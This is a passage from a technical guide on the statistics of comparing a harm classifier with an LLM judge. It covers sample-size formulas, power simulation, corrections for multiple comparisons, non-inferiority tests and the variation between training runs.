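The number of examples needed roughly halves if the disagreement rate halves, and roughly quadruples if the difference to be detected halves. Miller's worked example is close to one of these cells. Assuming a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two models' scores on one question, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and advises that new tests contain at least 1,000. For yes-or-no verdicts that variance is ψ − δ², so 1/9 corresponds to about 11% disagreement. If two systems disagree twice as often, detecting the same difference takes nearly 2,000 examples.

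### Where the disagreement rate comes from

Before the study, a team may be able to estimate each system's recall but not how often the two will disagree. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and the judge 85%, they could disagree on as few as 5% of those texts, if the classifier catches everything the judge does, or as many as 25%, if they never miss the same text. Connor's formula gives a sample size of 155 harmful examples for 5% disagreement and 783 for 25%.

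Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare two diagnostic tests. In *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017) planned a study of whether an extra scan improves the detection of pancreatic cancer. To detect a rise in recall from 81% to 90%, they needed between 186 and 598 patients, depending on how often the two procedures agreed. Planning for the largest sample is safe, but it assumes that the two tests share as few mistakes as possible. That is unlikely for two tests for the same disease, and just as unlikely for two systems that detect the same kind of harm.

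One remedy is to measure the disagreement rate on data the team already has. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, obtained the results of 144 models on a question-answering benchmark. How often two models agreed on the validation data correlated above 0.99 with how often they agreed on the test data. A team can therefore run both systems on its development examples and count how often they disagree. The estimate may be too low if the development examples are easier than the test, and it can be too high or too low if the classifier has trained on them.

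McCray and colleagues recommend checking the rate partway through and revising the target. They warn against putting the early figure directly into the formula, because a small sample can give an impossible target. With a slightly different early result, their own formula would have given a target of −22 patients. They instead estimate the overlap from all the early results together, within the range that the planned recalls allow.

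A labelling team can decide whether to extend the study without learning which system is ahead, by looking only at the total number of disagreements. If the systems are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, whatever the total, so extending the study based on the total doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm. Stopping as soon as one system is significantly ahead does raise that risk because, as Card and colleagues point out, anyone who keeps collecting data until a result is significant will always get one eventually.

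### Power by simulation

Formulas cover only simple designs. Card and colleagues recommend simulation as a general method. The team writes down the probabilities it expects, draws thousands of simulated test sets from them, and runs McNemar's test on each, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. The share of significant results in the right direction is the power. The same program can include repeated prompts, adjustable thresholds or any other complication the team can describe.

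In their worked example, two models are tested on 500 examples and agree on 90% of them. One model is 2 points more accurate, so it alone is right on 6% of the examples and the other alone is right on 4%. The power to detect this difference is only about 25%. With 2,000 examples it rises to nearly 80%, which is consistent with Connor's formula, which gives 1,960 examples for 80% power.

Low power also inflates the gaps that reach significance. With 500 examples, a measured gap has to be much larger than 2 points to pass the test, so the significant gaps in the simulation averaged 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 examples, they averaged 1.1 times the true gap. A significant lead in a small study is therefore probably overstated, and a team that picks a system on that basis should expect a smaller lead in use.

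Card and colleagues found this problem in widely used tests of language understanding. One of them, MRPC, had 1,725 examples and a minimum detectable difference of about 1.6 points, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average improvement of 0.6 points.

### How often leaderboards have enough examples

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the paired calculation to a public leaderboard, comparing every pair of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, for 40 comparisons in total. For each, Kotawala computed the number of questions needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the task had fewer. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved.

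A comparison counts as resolved only if z is at least 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) in either direction, which is a stricter requirement than statistical significance. In one example, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, about half the number that Kotawala's standard requires. The normal version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from an observed gap, since the result only restates the p-value. Kotawala accepts that this is true of any single comparison and offers the ratio between the actual and required number of questions as a guide to how large a benchmark should be. A team planning a new test would do better to calculate its size from the smallest difference that would change its decision than from a gap it has already observed.

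Pairing saved about as much in these data as in the running example. The paired requirement was a median of 2.15 times smaller than the unpaired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The models were similar to one another, though. A fine-tuned classifier and a prompted judge may share fewer of their errors, in which case pairing would save less. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.)

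Kotawala also describes a mistake that halves the calculated sample size. Someone who has only a calculator for separate groups may multiply its per-group result by 1 − r to allow for pairing. This works if the per-group result includes the variance of both groups, but gives half the correct number if it includes only one. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct paired requirement is 1,028 examples, and the mistake gives 515. In the running example, it gives about 166 harmful examples instead of 343, and the study's power drops to about 49%.

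Kotawala traces the error to Cohen's 1988 textbook formula and to two common programs, G*Power and R's pwr package, and reports that they give 736 per group for accuracies of 65% and 60%. That figure is surprising because the usual formula for separate groups gives about 1,468. Whatever the explanation, a team can test its own calculator on those two accuracies. If the answer is near 736, the team should double it before allowing for pairing.

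### Thresholds, precision and F1

In the running example, the classifier has both higher recall and a higher false-positive rate, so comparing the two systems at one setting can't show which better separates harmful from harmless text. The same is true of the comparison between CompanionGuard and Claude Sonnet 5.

The fairest comparison is at the same false-positive rate. If the judge returns only Yes or No, only the classifier can be adjusted. The team raises the classifier's threshold until its false-positive rate falls to the judge's 0.5%, and then compares recall. The classifier is the better system at that rate if it catches more harmful texts than the judge's 85%. If both systems produce scores, the team can set both to the false-positive rate its product can tolerate.

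The team should choose the classifier's threshold using examples outside the test set. Otherwise it fits the classifier to chance features of the test examples, an advantage the judge doesn't get. The false-alarm rates will also match only approximately, since a rate of 0.5% on 3,450 harmless examples is about 17 false alarms, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 0.8%. Changing the threshold also changes the disagreement rate and the difference in recall, so the team should set it before using Connor's formula.

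McNemar's test doesn't work for precision or F1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and the two systems flag different texts, so they have no common set of examples on which to count disagreements. The usual solution is the paired bootstrap. A program draws n examples at random from a test set of n, allowing repeats, and keeps each example's label and both verdicts together. It then computes the difference between the two systems' F1 scores on the new set. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. If the team fixed the numbers of harmful and harmless examples in advance, the program should draw from each group separately.

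In Kotawala's simulations of accuracy with 500 examples, the paired bootstrap's false-alarm rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of 5%, and its power matched that of McNemar's test. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula is enough, but this doesn't apply to F1, which isn't a simple average.

A comparison on F1 can also hide the differences that matter most to the team. On 343 harmful and 3,450 harmless examples, the classifier's F1 in the running example would be 90.0% and the judge's 89.5%. A bootstrap would very probably find no significant difference, although one system catches 5 percentage points more of the harmful examples and the other raises half as many false alarms. The bootstrap interval also applies only to this mix of harmful and harmless texts.

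### Several responses to the same prompt

All the calculations so far assume that the examples are independent. In safety tests they often aren't, because many are responses to the same harmful request or to rewordings of it. If the judge misclassifies a request about a particular drug, it may be wrong about every response to it, so 20 labelled responses to that request give much less information than 20 labelled responses to different requests.

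The design effect is the factor by which this raises the requirement:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

To compare two systems, the team scores each response +1 when only the classifier is right, −1 when only the judge is right and 0 when they agree. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between these scores for responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

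| Responses per prompt | Design effect | Prompts needed | Labelled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 343 | 343 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 124 | 620 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 83 | 1,660 |

These figures are for the difference in recall in the running example and count only harmful responses. Going from 5 responses per prompt to 20 reduces the number of prompts needed by 41 but adds more than a thousand labels. At this correlation, the team needs at least 69 prompts, however many responses it collects for each. If labels are the main expense, the best design is to collect one response to each of many prompts.

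The effect of this correction varies widely between benchmarks. Miller measured it on three, using Anthropic models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

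Even a small correlation matters if the groups are big. Kotawala grouped 12,032 questions from one benchmark by subject, with an average of 859 questions in each of 14 groups. For one pair of models the correlation was just 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5, and the number of questions required rose from 432 to 13,621. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Of nine comparisons between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, four were unresolved without grouping, six when questions were grouped by subject, and all nine when they were grouped by difficulty. In a jailbreak test, the natural group is an original harmful request together with all its rewordings and responses. The bootstrap should also draw whole groups instead of single responses.

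### Many comparisons at once

A team rarely compares just two systems. It may compare one classifier with five judges, or with one judge given five sets of instructions. Even if all six systems were equally accurate, each of the five tests against the classifier would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, so the chance of at least one such error would be well above 5%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a 5% level becomes 1% for each test, z(α/2) rises from 1.96 to 2.58, and the number of harmful examples needed in the running example rises from 343 to 511. Holm's method always detects at least as many differences as Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For the 40 comparisons on Kotawala's leaderboard,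 Bonferroni's correction multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.11 and raises the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14.

The team can instead choose the judge on development data and take only the best one to the test set. It then makes one comparison and still needs only 343 harmful examples. This also avoids an inflated test score, because the judge that scores best of five on any set of examples has probably been lucky on that set.

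Comparing two systems on both recall and false-positive rate also involves two comparisons. McCray and colleagues calculate a sample size for each and run the study at the larger one. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020), first tests whether the two systems differ on either measure. It tests each measure separately only if they do, usually with Holm's correction. For studies of between 100 and 1,000 examples, it uses McNemar's test with a continuity correction. Fagerland and colleagues found this test to be as overcautious as the exact test, so the mid-p version would be a better choice at those sizes.

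If a team needs to detect both differences, 80% power on each test gives only a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of doing so, because the harmful and harmless examples are separate samples. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs about 89% power, which takes about 450 harmful examples instead of 343 and a similar increase in harmless ones.

Checking the result repeatedly as data comes in also counts as making multiple comparisons. Some methods let an analyst check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. Kotawala found that such a method slightly more than doubled the number of examples needed on the benchmark of 12,032 questions.

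### Showing that one system is no worse

Often a team would accept a judge that is no better than the classifier, for example because the judge is easier to update. The team then needs to know whether it can switch without losing much recall, and a result of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that.

The right design is a non-inferiority test. Before the study, the team sets a margin, which is the most recall it is willing to lose, for example 3 points. It then has to show that the judge's recall is no more than 3 points below the classifier's. *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives a version of the test for paired data, which becomes McNemar's test when the margin is zero. The team computes a 90% confidence interval for the judge's recall minus the classifier's, and the judge passes if the lower end is above −3 points. Because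 only the lower end matters, a judge whose recall is exactly 3 points worse has a 5% chance of passing.

For planning, an approximate formula is

n = ( z(α) + z(β) )² × (ψ − δ²) / (margin − δ)²

where δ is now the amount by which the judge's recall is truly lower, and z(α) is 1.645 for a one-sided level of 5%. Suppose that the two systems have equal recall and disagree on 11% of harmful examples, 5.5% in each direction. With a margin of 3 points, the team needs 756 harmful examples, more than twice the 343 that would detect a gap of 5 points. With the stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, it needs 960.

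The required number of examples depends heavily on the assumption that there is no true difference between the systems. If the judge is really 1 point worse, which is still well within the margin, the number rises from 756 to about 1,700. Fewer examples are needed when the systems rarely disagree, but by Tango's method, establishing a margin of 3 points takes at least 88 harmful examples even if they never disagree in the study.

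Tango notes that two diagnostic tests are equivalent only if they match on harmless cases as well as harmful ones. A judge that flagged everything would pass any test of recall. If the team accepts a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the false-positive rate and the systems disagree on 1.1% of harmless texts, it needs about 7,560 harmless examples, ten times as many examples as for recall.

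## Variation between training runs of the classifier

The harm classifier in the running example is one trained model with a recall of 90%. If the team retrained it with a different training seed, its recall might be 88% or 92%. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data and the initial weights of new layers. McNemar's test and Connor's formula don't account for this variation. Whether the team can also ignore it depends on what the team is trying to decide.

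### One checkpoint or the whole recipe

A checkpoint is the classifier produced by one training run. A training recipe is the data, base model and settings used in training, and a team can train any number of checkpoints from the same recipe. A team can ask whether a particular checkpoint is better than the judge, or whether the recipe produces classifiers that are better than the judge. The training seed matters only for the second question.

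Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between a single trained model and its training recipe in *The MultiBERTs*. They studied BERT, a small language model that many classifiers start from. Most research on BERT used a single published checkpoint, so they trained 25 more with nearly the same recipe. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than all of them on another. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, but the original checkpoint's scores were still not always typical of the recipe.

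A team that will deploy a model it has already trained needs to evaluate only that checkpoint, so it can ignore variation between training runs and use the methods for paired examples unchanged. The same is true for anyone who downloads a public classifier. Gao, for instance, tested one released classifier, so the 12.9-point lead applies to that model and doesn't show what lead a retrained model would have.

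A researcher who publishes a method needs to know how the training recipe compares with the judge, because readers will train their own checkpoints. A team that retrains every month can either test each new checkpoint against the judge before release or use several training runs to choose once between the recipe and the judge.

Drawing conclusions about a recipe from one checkpoint produces false alarms. Suppose that the recipe's average recall equals the judge's, that recall varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the two systems disagree on 11% of harmful examples. The checkpoint the team trains will then usually be a little better or worse than the judge. With 343 harmful examples, McNemar's test finds a significant difference 19% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. This rises to 36% with 1,000 examples and 59% with 3,430. The test correctly detects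 a difference between the checkpoint and the judge, but more labels only make the team more certain about that checkpoint, and another training run may produce a different one.

Seed variation also makes it harder to plan a test of a single checkpoint, because the team doesn't know how good its checkpoint will be. If the average lead over the judge is 5 points, checkpoints one standard deviation below and above average lead by 3 and 7 points. Detecting a 3-point lead takes 957 harmful examples, compared with 174 for a 7-point lead.

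### The variance of the measured lead

To compare a recipe with the judge, the team trains S checkpoints with different seeds, tests them all on the same n examples, and averages their leads over the judge. As before, each checkpoint scores +1, −1 or 0 on each example. These scores differ from the recipe's true average lead for three reasons: the checkpoint may be better or worse than the recipe's average, the example may suit the classifier or the judge, and the checkpoint may happen to do better or worse on that example than the first two effects explain. Statisticians call this third effect the interaction.

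The variance of the average over S checkpoints and n examples is therefore

variance = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(example)/n + σ²(interaction)/(nS)

Here σ(seed) is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true recalls, the recalls they would have on an unlimited supply of harmful texts. More labels don't reduce the seed term, and more training runs don't reduce the example term. The formula leaves out variation in the judge's verdicts.

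In a test of one checkpoint, the example and interaction variances add up to about ψ − δ², the quantity in Connor's formula. In the running example, this is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The team can separate the two variances by training two checkpoints and counting how often they disagree. If a share p of all checkpoints would catch a given text, the interaction variance for that text is p(1 − p), and two checkpoints disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The interaction variance is therefore half the rate at which two checkpoints disagree. If they disagree on 10% of harmful examples, the interaction variance is 0.05, which leaves 0.0575 for the example variance.

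### Trading training runs against labels

Suppose the seed standard deviation in the running example is 2 points of recall and the team knows this. For 80% power, the true lead of 5 points has to be at least 2.8016 standard errors, so the variance can be at most (0.05/2.8016)², or 0.0003185. With one run, the seed variance alone is 0.02², or 0.0004, so the study cannot reach 80% power however many examples people label. Its power is about 46% with 343 harmful examples, 60% with 1,000 and about 70% with an unlimited number.

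With two runs, the seed term falls to 0.0002. That leaves 0.0001185 for the examples, so the comparison needs 0.1075/0.0001185 = 907 harmful examples. With three runs it needs 581, and with five it needs 451. The next table repeats the calculation for other seed standard deviations.

| Seed standard deviation | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 366 | 351 | 347 | 343 |
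| 1 point | 492 | 400 | 377 | 360 |
| 2 points | Never | 907 | 581 | 451 |
| 3 points | Never | Never | About 5,800 | 776 |

With no variation between seeds, this calculation gives 338 examples. Connor's formula gives slightly more, 343, because it also allows for the larger variance that would apply if the systems were equally accurate.

If the seed standard deviation is 0.5 points, extra runs are hardly worth doing. At 2 points, a third run reduces the number of labels needed by 326, a fourth by 89 and a fifth by 41. The third run is almost certainly a better choice than labelling 326 more texts. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning a classifier took between 10 minutes and an hour on a small dataset, and up to 24 hours for the largest models on a big one. Few teams could collect and label 326 harmful texts in that time.

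The figures in the table are upper limits because they don't divide the interaction variance by the number of runs. If that variance is 0.05, the requirements at 2 points fall to about 700 examples for two runs, 400 for three and 280 for five. Five runs need fewer examples than the 343 for a single checkpoint because averaging over several checkpoints reduces the random variation in their results on individual texts. A team that hasn't measured how often its checkpoints disagree should use the table.

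### Why checkpoints look more different than they are

A team can only measure its checkpoints' recall on a finite test set, and these measured recalls vary more than the true ones. Suppose every checkpoint would catch exactly 90% of harmful texts in the long run, but each misses different borderline cases. With an interaction variance of 0.05, their measured recalls on 343 harmful examples would still have a standard deviation of √(0.05/343), or 1.2 points. If the true recalls had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 0, the measured standard deviation would typically be about 2.3.

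Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proves that the variance measured on a test set overstates the true variance on average, and gives a correction:

σ²(seed) = n/(n − 1) × ( measured variance − sum of the variances on each example/n² )

The variance on each example is p(1 − p), where p is now the share of training runs that get it right. Jordan applied the correction to 60,000 training runs of a small image classifier. It reduced the standard deviation of their accuracies on 10,000 test images from 0.149 to 0.033 percentage points. Each run's errors were almost independent across images, so a run that got one borderline image right was hardly more likely to get another right.

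Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, which is much closer to fine-tuning a harm classifier. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points before correction and 0.21 after, so almost all the variation was luck on the test set. For BERT-large, it was 2.24 points before correction and 2.08 after, so almost all the variation came from real differences between the trained models. BERT-large is known for unstable fine-tuning, and Jordan cites earlier work that proposes ways to reduce the problem, including longer training with a smaller learning rate.

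The running example's variation of 2 points between training runs is therefore close to what Jordan found for an unstable training recipe. If the variation were 0.21 points, as it was for BERT-base, one run and 342 harmful examples would be enough.

Jordan also shows how to estimate the interaction variance without training a second checkpoint. The method assumes class-wise calibration, which means, for example, that among texts flagged as harmful by 30% of checkpoints, about 30% are harmful. When this holds, the interaction variance in a yes-or-no task is half the average error rate. The classifier in the running example misses 10% of harmful texts, so the estimate would again be 0.05. But Jordan's proof covers harmful and harmless examples together, so the estimate is only a rough guide for harmful examples alone, and counting disagreements between two checkpoints is safer.

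The correction works best with many runs. With three, the estimate is so noisy that it can be negative. A negative estimate suggests that the team can't distinguish its seed variation from chance variation on the test set.

### Spreads measured on harm classifiers

Recent papers on harm classifiers report variation between training runs that ranges from negligible to large, depending on the measure. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, ARBITER, to argue for both a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt before giving a verdict. They trained it separately on three datasets, using three seeds for each, and tested every version on all three datasets. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points.

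Even these small spreads are larger than some of the leads in the same paper. On one test set, ARBITER's average F1 is 89.10 and its best rival's is 89.02, a lead of 0.08 points, while the standard deviation across ARBITER's seeds is 0.20. Another comparison measures how much each part of the training method contributes. For the version trained on the ToxicChat dataset and tested on AEGIS2.0, removing one part lowers F1 from 80.06 to 76.95. But the full method averages 78.86 over three seeds, so the 80.06 appears to come from a single, lucky run. Using the average instead reduces the apparent benefit of that part by more than a third.

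A classifier's F1 can also stay steady while its false-positive rate varies between runs. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a detector that reads a chatbot's internal activations and predicts whether its response is harmful. Across three runs, tested on 284 harmful and 1,441 safe responses, F1 averaged 0.838 with a standard deviation of 0.004, while the false-positive rate averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. By Jordan's shortcut, luck on individual responses would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.35 points, so most of the variation in the false-positive rate probably reflects real differences between the runs.

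The 5.0% false-positive rate in the main results of Garg and colleagues comes from one of these runs. Their average over the three runs implies that the other two had rates of about 2.8%. A rival detector in the same comparison had a rate of 2.6%. TRACE would have nearly matched it with either of the other seeds, but in the main results TRACE raises almost twice as many false alarms.

Nearly all of this variation comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5, which was stricter for some checkpoints than for others. The three runs barely differed in AUROC, the probability that a harmful response gets a higher score than a safe one. A team can remove much of this variation by setting a separate threshold for each checkpoint, so that all have the same false-positive rate, and then comparing recall. A recipe evaluated this way will probably need fewer runs than one evaluated with a fixed threshold.

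TRACE's second and third runs changed both the random seed and the split of the data into training and validation sets, so the spread across its three runs includes variation from both. It doesn't include variation from retraining the learned set of activation patterns, because all three runs reused the same set.

An older study by Baldini and colleagues found the widest spread, in how evenly a classifier treats different groups of texts. They fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to detect toxic text and varied the seed. For the largest, DeBERTa-large, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) on one dataset stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. They also compared texts that mention religion with texts that don't, and took the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in false-positive rate. This equalised-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 depending on the seed. Some of that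 range is due to chance in the test set, since each group contains fewer examples than the whole. Still, two checkpoints with similar accuracy could treat religious content very differently, so a team that cares about this needs to measure the gap on the checkpoint it deploys.

Up to five of Baldini and colleagues' runs on each dataset failed altogether, and they excluded these from the averages in one of their experiments. This is reasonable if the team would notice a failed run and train again, but then the check for failure is part of the recipe, and the team should apply the same rule in its own study. The calculations here also assume that recalls follow a normal curve, which isn't true of a recipe that occasionally fails.

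Seed variation may be larger on texts unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on photographs. The corrected standard deviation between them was 0.034 points on new photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. In ARBITER, the standard deviation of F1 was also higher on unfamiliar data, averaging 0.3 points when the test set matched the training data and 0.55 when it didn't, although three seeds are far too few to be sure of this. Harm classifiers often face new slang and new jailbreaks, so a standard deviation measured on familiar texts may underestimate how much they vary in use.

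### What a change of seed leaves out

The random choices within a training run are only one reason why two classifiers from similar recipes differ. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) changed one source of variation at a time on five tasks, two of which involved fine-tuning BERT, with 200 runs for most sources. Redrawing the data had the largest effect. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the data or searching again for the best settings, such as the learning rate, had about as much effect as the initial weights.

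Bouthillier and colleagues changed both the training set and the test set each time they redrew the data. On the three classification tasks, the variation they observed matched a binomial calculation of test-set noise, so most of the effect of the data probably came from the limited size of the test set. The example term in the variance formula represents this effect. A team with only a few hundred labels should expect to gain more from labelling more examples than from more training runs, unless its training recipe is unusually unstable.

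A team should change the data split, the data order and the initial weights together in each run, since this takes no extra compute. If it searches for good settings once and then trains five checkpoints that differ only in their initial weights, any luck in the search affects all five equally, so averaging them doesn't remove it. In the best case that Bouthillier and colleagues describe, any number of such runs was only as precise as two repetitions of the whole process, including the search. Varying everything except the search was as precise as between 2 and 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task, and 100 of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the complete ones.

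A team that retrains monthly on fresh data should vary the training data too. If it also changes the base model, the spread between runs may grow again. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 32% of the variance in how often small chat models comply with jailbreaks to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later safety training, with wide margins of error.

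Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of training each system once and declaring a winner if the lead is as large as a typical published improvement. This gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend comparing the systems across paired runs and declaring a winner only if it beats the other in at least 75% of them.

For a team that retrains monthly, the share of new checkpoints that have a higher recall than the judge may be a more useful measure than the average lead. If the average lead is 5 points and the seed standard deviation is 2, that share will be more than 99%. If the average lead is 2 points, about one checkpoint in six will have a lower recall than the judge, and the team should test each one before releasing it.

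### Estimating the spread from a few runs

The table of runs and labels assumes the seed standard deviation is known. In practice, a team usually estimates it from the same few runs, and the estimate is poor. If recall is normally distributed across checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier that replaces 1.96 |
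|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | 12.71 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 2.26 |

The true standard deviation behind TRACE's 1.3 points could therefore be anywhere between 0.7 and 8 points. Some of the tenfold difference between ARBITER's smallest and largest standard deviations is probably noise as well.

The last column shows the effect of this uncertainty. When a team estimates a standard deviation from a few values, it has to use the t-distribution, whose wider tails allow for the chance that the estimate is too small. With three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30. On a very large test set, where seed variation is the only uncertainty, a measured lead would have to be 4.30 × 2/√3, or about 5 points, to be significant. If the team knew the standard deviation, 2.3 points would be enough.

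On such a test set, the power to detect the 5-point lead would be about 22% with two runs, 62% with three, 90% with four and 98% with five. If the standard deviation were known, even two runs would give 94%.

The loss is smaller on test sets of a realistic size because most of the uncertainty then comes from the examples, and hundreds of examples are enough to estimate that part well. Satterthwaite's approximation gives a multiplier for the combined uncertainty from examples and runs. By that method, three runs and 581 examples, which should give 80% power, give about 73% when the team estimates the standard deviation from the three runs. Five runs and 451 examples give about 79%, but two runs and 907 examples give only about 40%.

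A team that doesn't know how much results vary between runs of its training recipe should therefore plan for five runs. Teams that retrain regularly may be able to get a better estimate by scoring their old checkpoints on the current test set, which requires no new labels. The checkpoints must come from essentially the same recipe, which excludes runs from a search over different settings.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

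Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap extends the paired bootstrap to training runs. One of its designs compares many checkpoints with a single fixed baseline, which suits comparing a classifier with an LLM judge.

The team first stores the verdict of every checkpoint on every example, together with the judge's verdict and the reference label. The program then repeats these steps several thousand times:

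1. Draw S checkpoints at random from the S available, allowing repeats.
2. Draw n examples at random from the n available, also allowing repeats, and use the same examples for every checkpoint drawn.
3. Compute each drawn checkpoint's lead over the judge on those examples, and average the leads.

The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval for the recipe's lead. Because the program redraws checkpoints and examples together, the interval reflects variation in both, and the team doesn't have to estimate the terms of the variance formula separately. The method also works for F1, although Sellam and colleagues prove it only for simple averages such as accuracy and conjecture that the proof extends to other measures.

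With few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Resampling three checkpoints with replacement understates the seed variance by a third on average, and resampling five understates it by a fifth. The method also doesn't account for the wide tails of the t-distribution. Sellam and colleagues had 25 checkpoints, so these problems hardly affected their results. A team with three to five checkpoints should also calculate the interval from the variance formula with the t multiplier, and report the wider of the two intervals.

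### Simulating a study before paying for it

Simulation, which Card and colleagues recommend for planning comparisons on paired examples, also works when the checkpoints vary. For the running example, the program carries out these steps for each simulated study:

1. Draw a true recall for each of the S checkpoints from a normal curve with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 points.
2. Decide for each of the n harmful examples whether the judge catches it, with a probability of 85%.
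3. Give each example a value of p, the share of all checkpoints that would catch it. The average should be 96.5% for examples that the judge catches and 53.3% for those it misses, which reproduces the 8% and 3% disagreement rates.
4. For each checkpoint, raise or lower all the values of p until their average equals that checkpoint's true recall, and then draw its verdict on every example.
5. Compute the average lead and its confidence interval, and record whether the interval lies wholly above zero.

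The team can then change S and n until it finds the cheapest combination for which 80% of the simulated intervals lie above zero.

The third step needs the most thought because it determines how much the checkpoints' mistakes overlap. If every p is either 0 or 1, all checkpoints miss the same texts, the interaction variance is zero, and extra runs reduce only the seed term. If all the examples in each of the two groups have the same p, the interaction variance is highest, at about 0.066. The team can choose a spread of p between these extremes that matches how often two of its own checkpoints disagree.

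The team should also run the simulation with the recipe's average recall set to 85%, the same as the judge's, and with values of p consistent with that average. About 5% of the simulated studies should then find a significant difference in either direction. If many more do, the chosen interval is too narrow for the number of runs.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Reporting only the best of several checkpoints tends to overstate a recipe's average recall. If recall is normally distributed across checkpoints, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's true average, the highest of five is 1.16 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above.

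In the running example, the measured recalls on 343 harmful examples have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the best of five runs would score about 2.7 points above the recipe's average. Reporting only that run would make a recipe exactly as good as the judge seem about 2.7 points better, and a true lead of 5 points look like nearly 8. Claims about a recipe should be based on the average of all the runs, reported with the number of runs and their standard deviation.

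A team that needs one checkpoint to deploy can sensibly train several and keep the best. The gain depends on how much of the measured spread reflects real differences between checkpoints. If the true standard deviation is 2 points, the best of five would score 2.7 points above average on the test set, and about 2.0 of those points would carry over to new texts. With BERT-base's standard deviation of 0.21 points, the best of five would score 1.4 points above average on the test set, but only 0.04 points would carry over.

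In Jordan's experiments, the 15% of BERT-base checkpoints that did best on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data, so choosing checkpoints by validation score barely improved test results. For BERT-large, validation and test scores were much more closely related, and Jordan considers repeated training worthwhile for that model.

A team that selects a checkpoint should use development data to do so, as it would when choosing among judges. It can then compare the selected checkpoint with the judge as it would any single classifier. If the team plans to train five checkpoints and keep the best each time it retrains, the selection is part of the training recipe. To measure the recipe's average performance, the team has to repeat the whole procedure, with five training runs per repetition.

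## Variation in the judge's verdicts

An LLM judge has no training seed for the team to vary, because the team doesn't train it. Its verdict on the same text can still change for three reasons:

- **Call-to-call flips.** The same model, given the same instructions and the same text, returns different verdicts on two calls.
- **Prompt wording.** Two sets of instructions with the same meaning produce different verdicts.
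- **Model version.** The provider updates or replaces the model, and verdicts change although the team has changed nothing.

Repeating a call averages out only the changes in verdict between identical calls. A hundred calls with one prompt give a precise measurement of the judge's verdicts with that prompt and version of the model, but no information about other prompts or versions.

### Flips between identical calls

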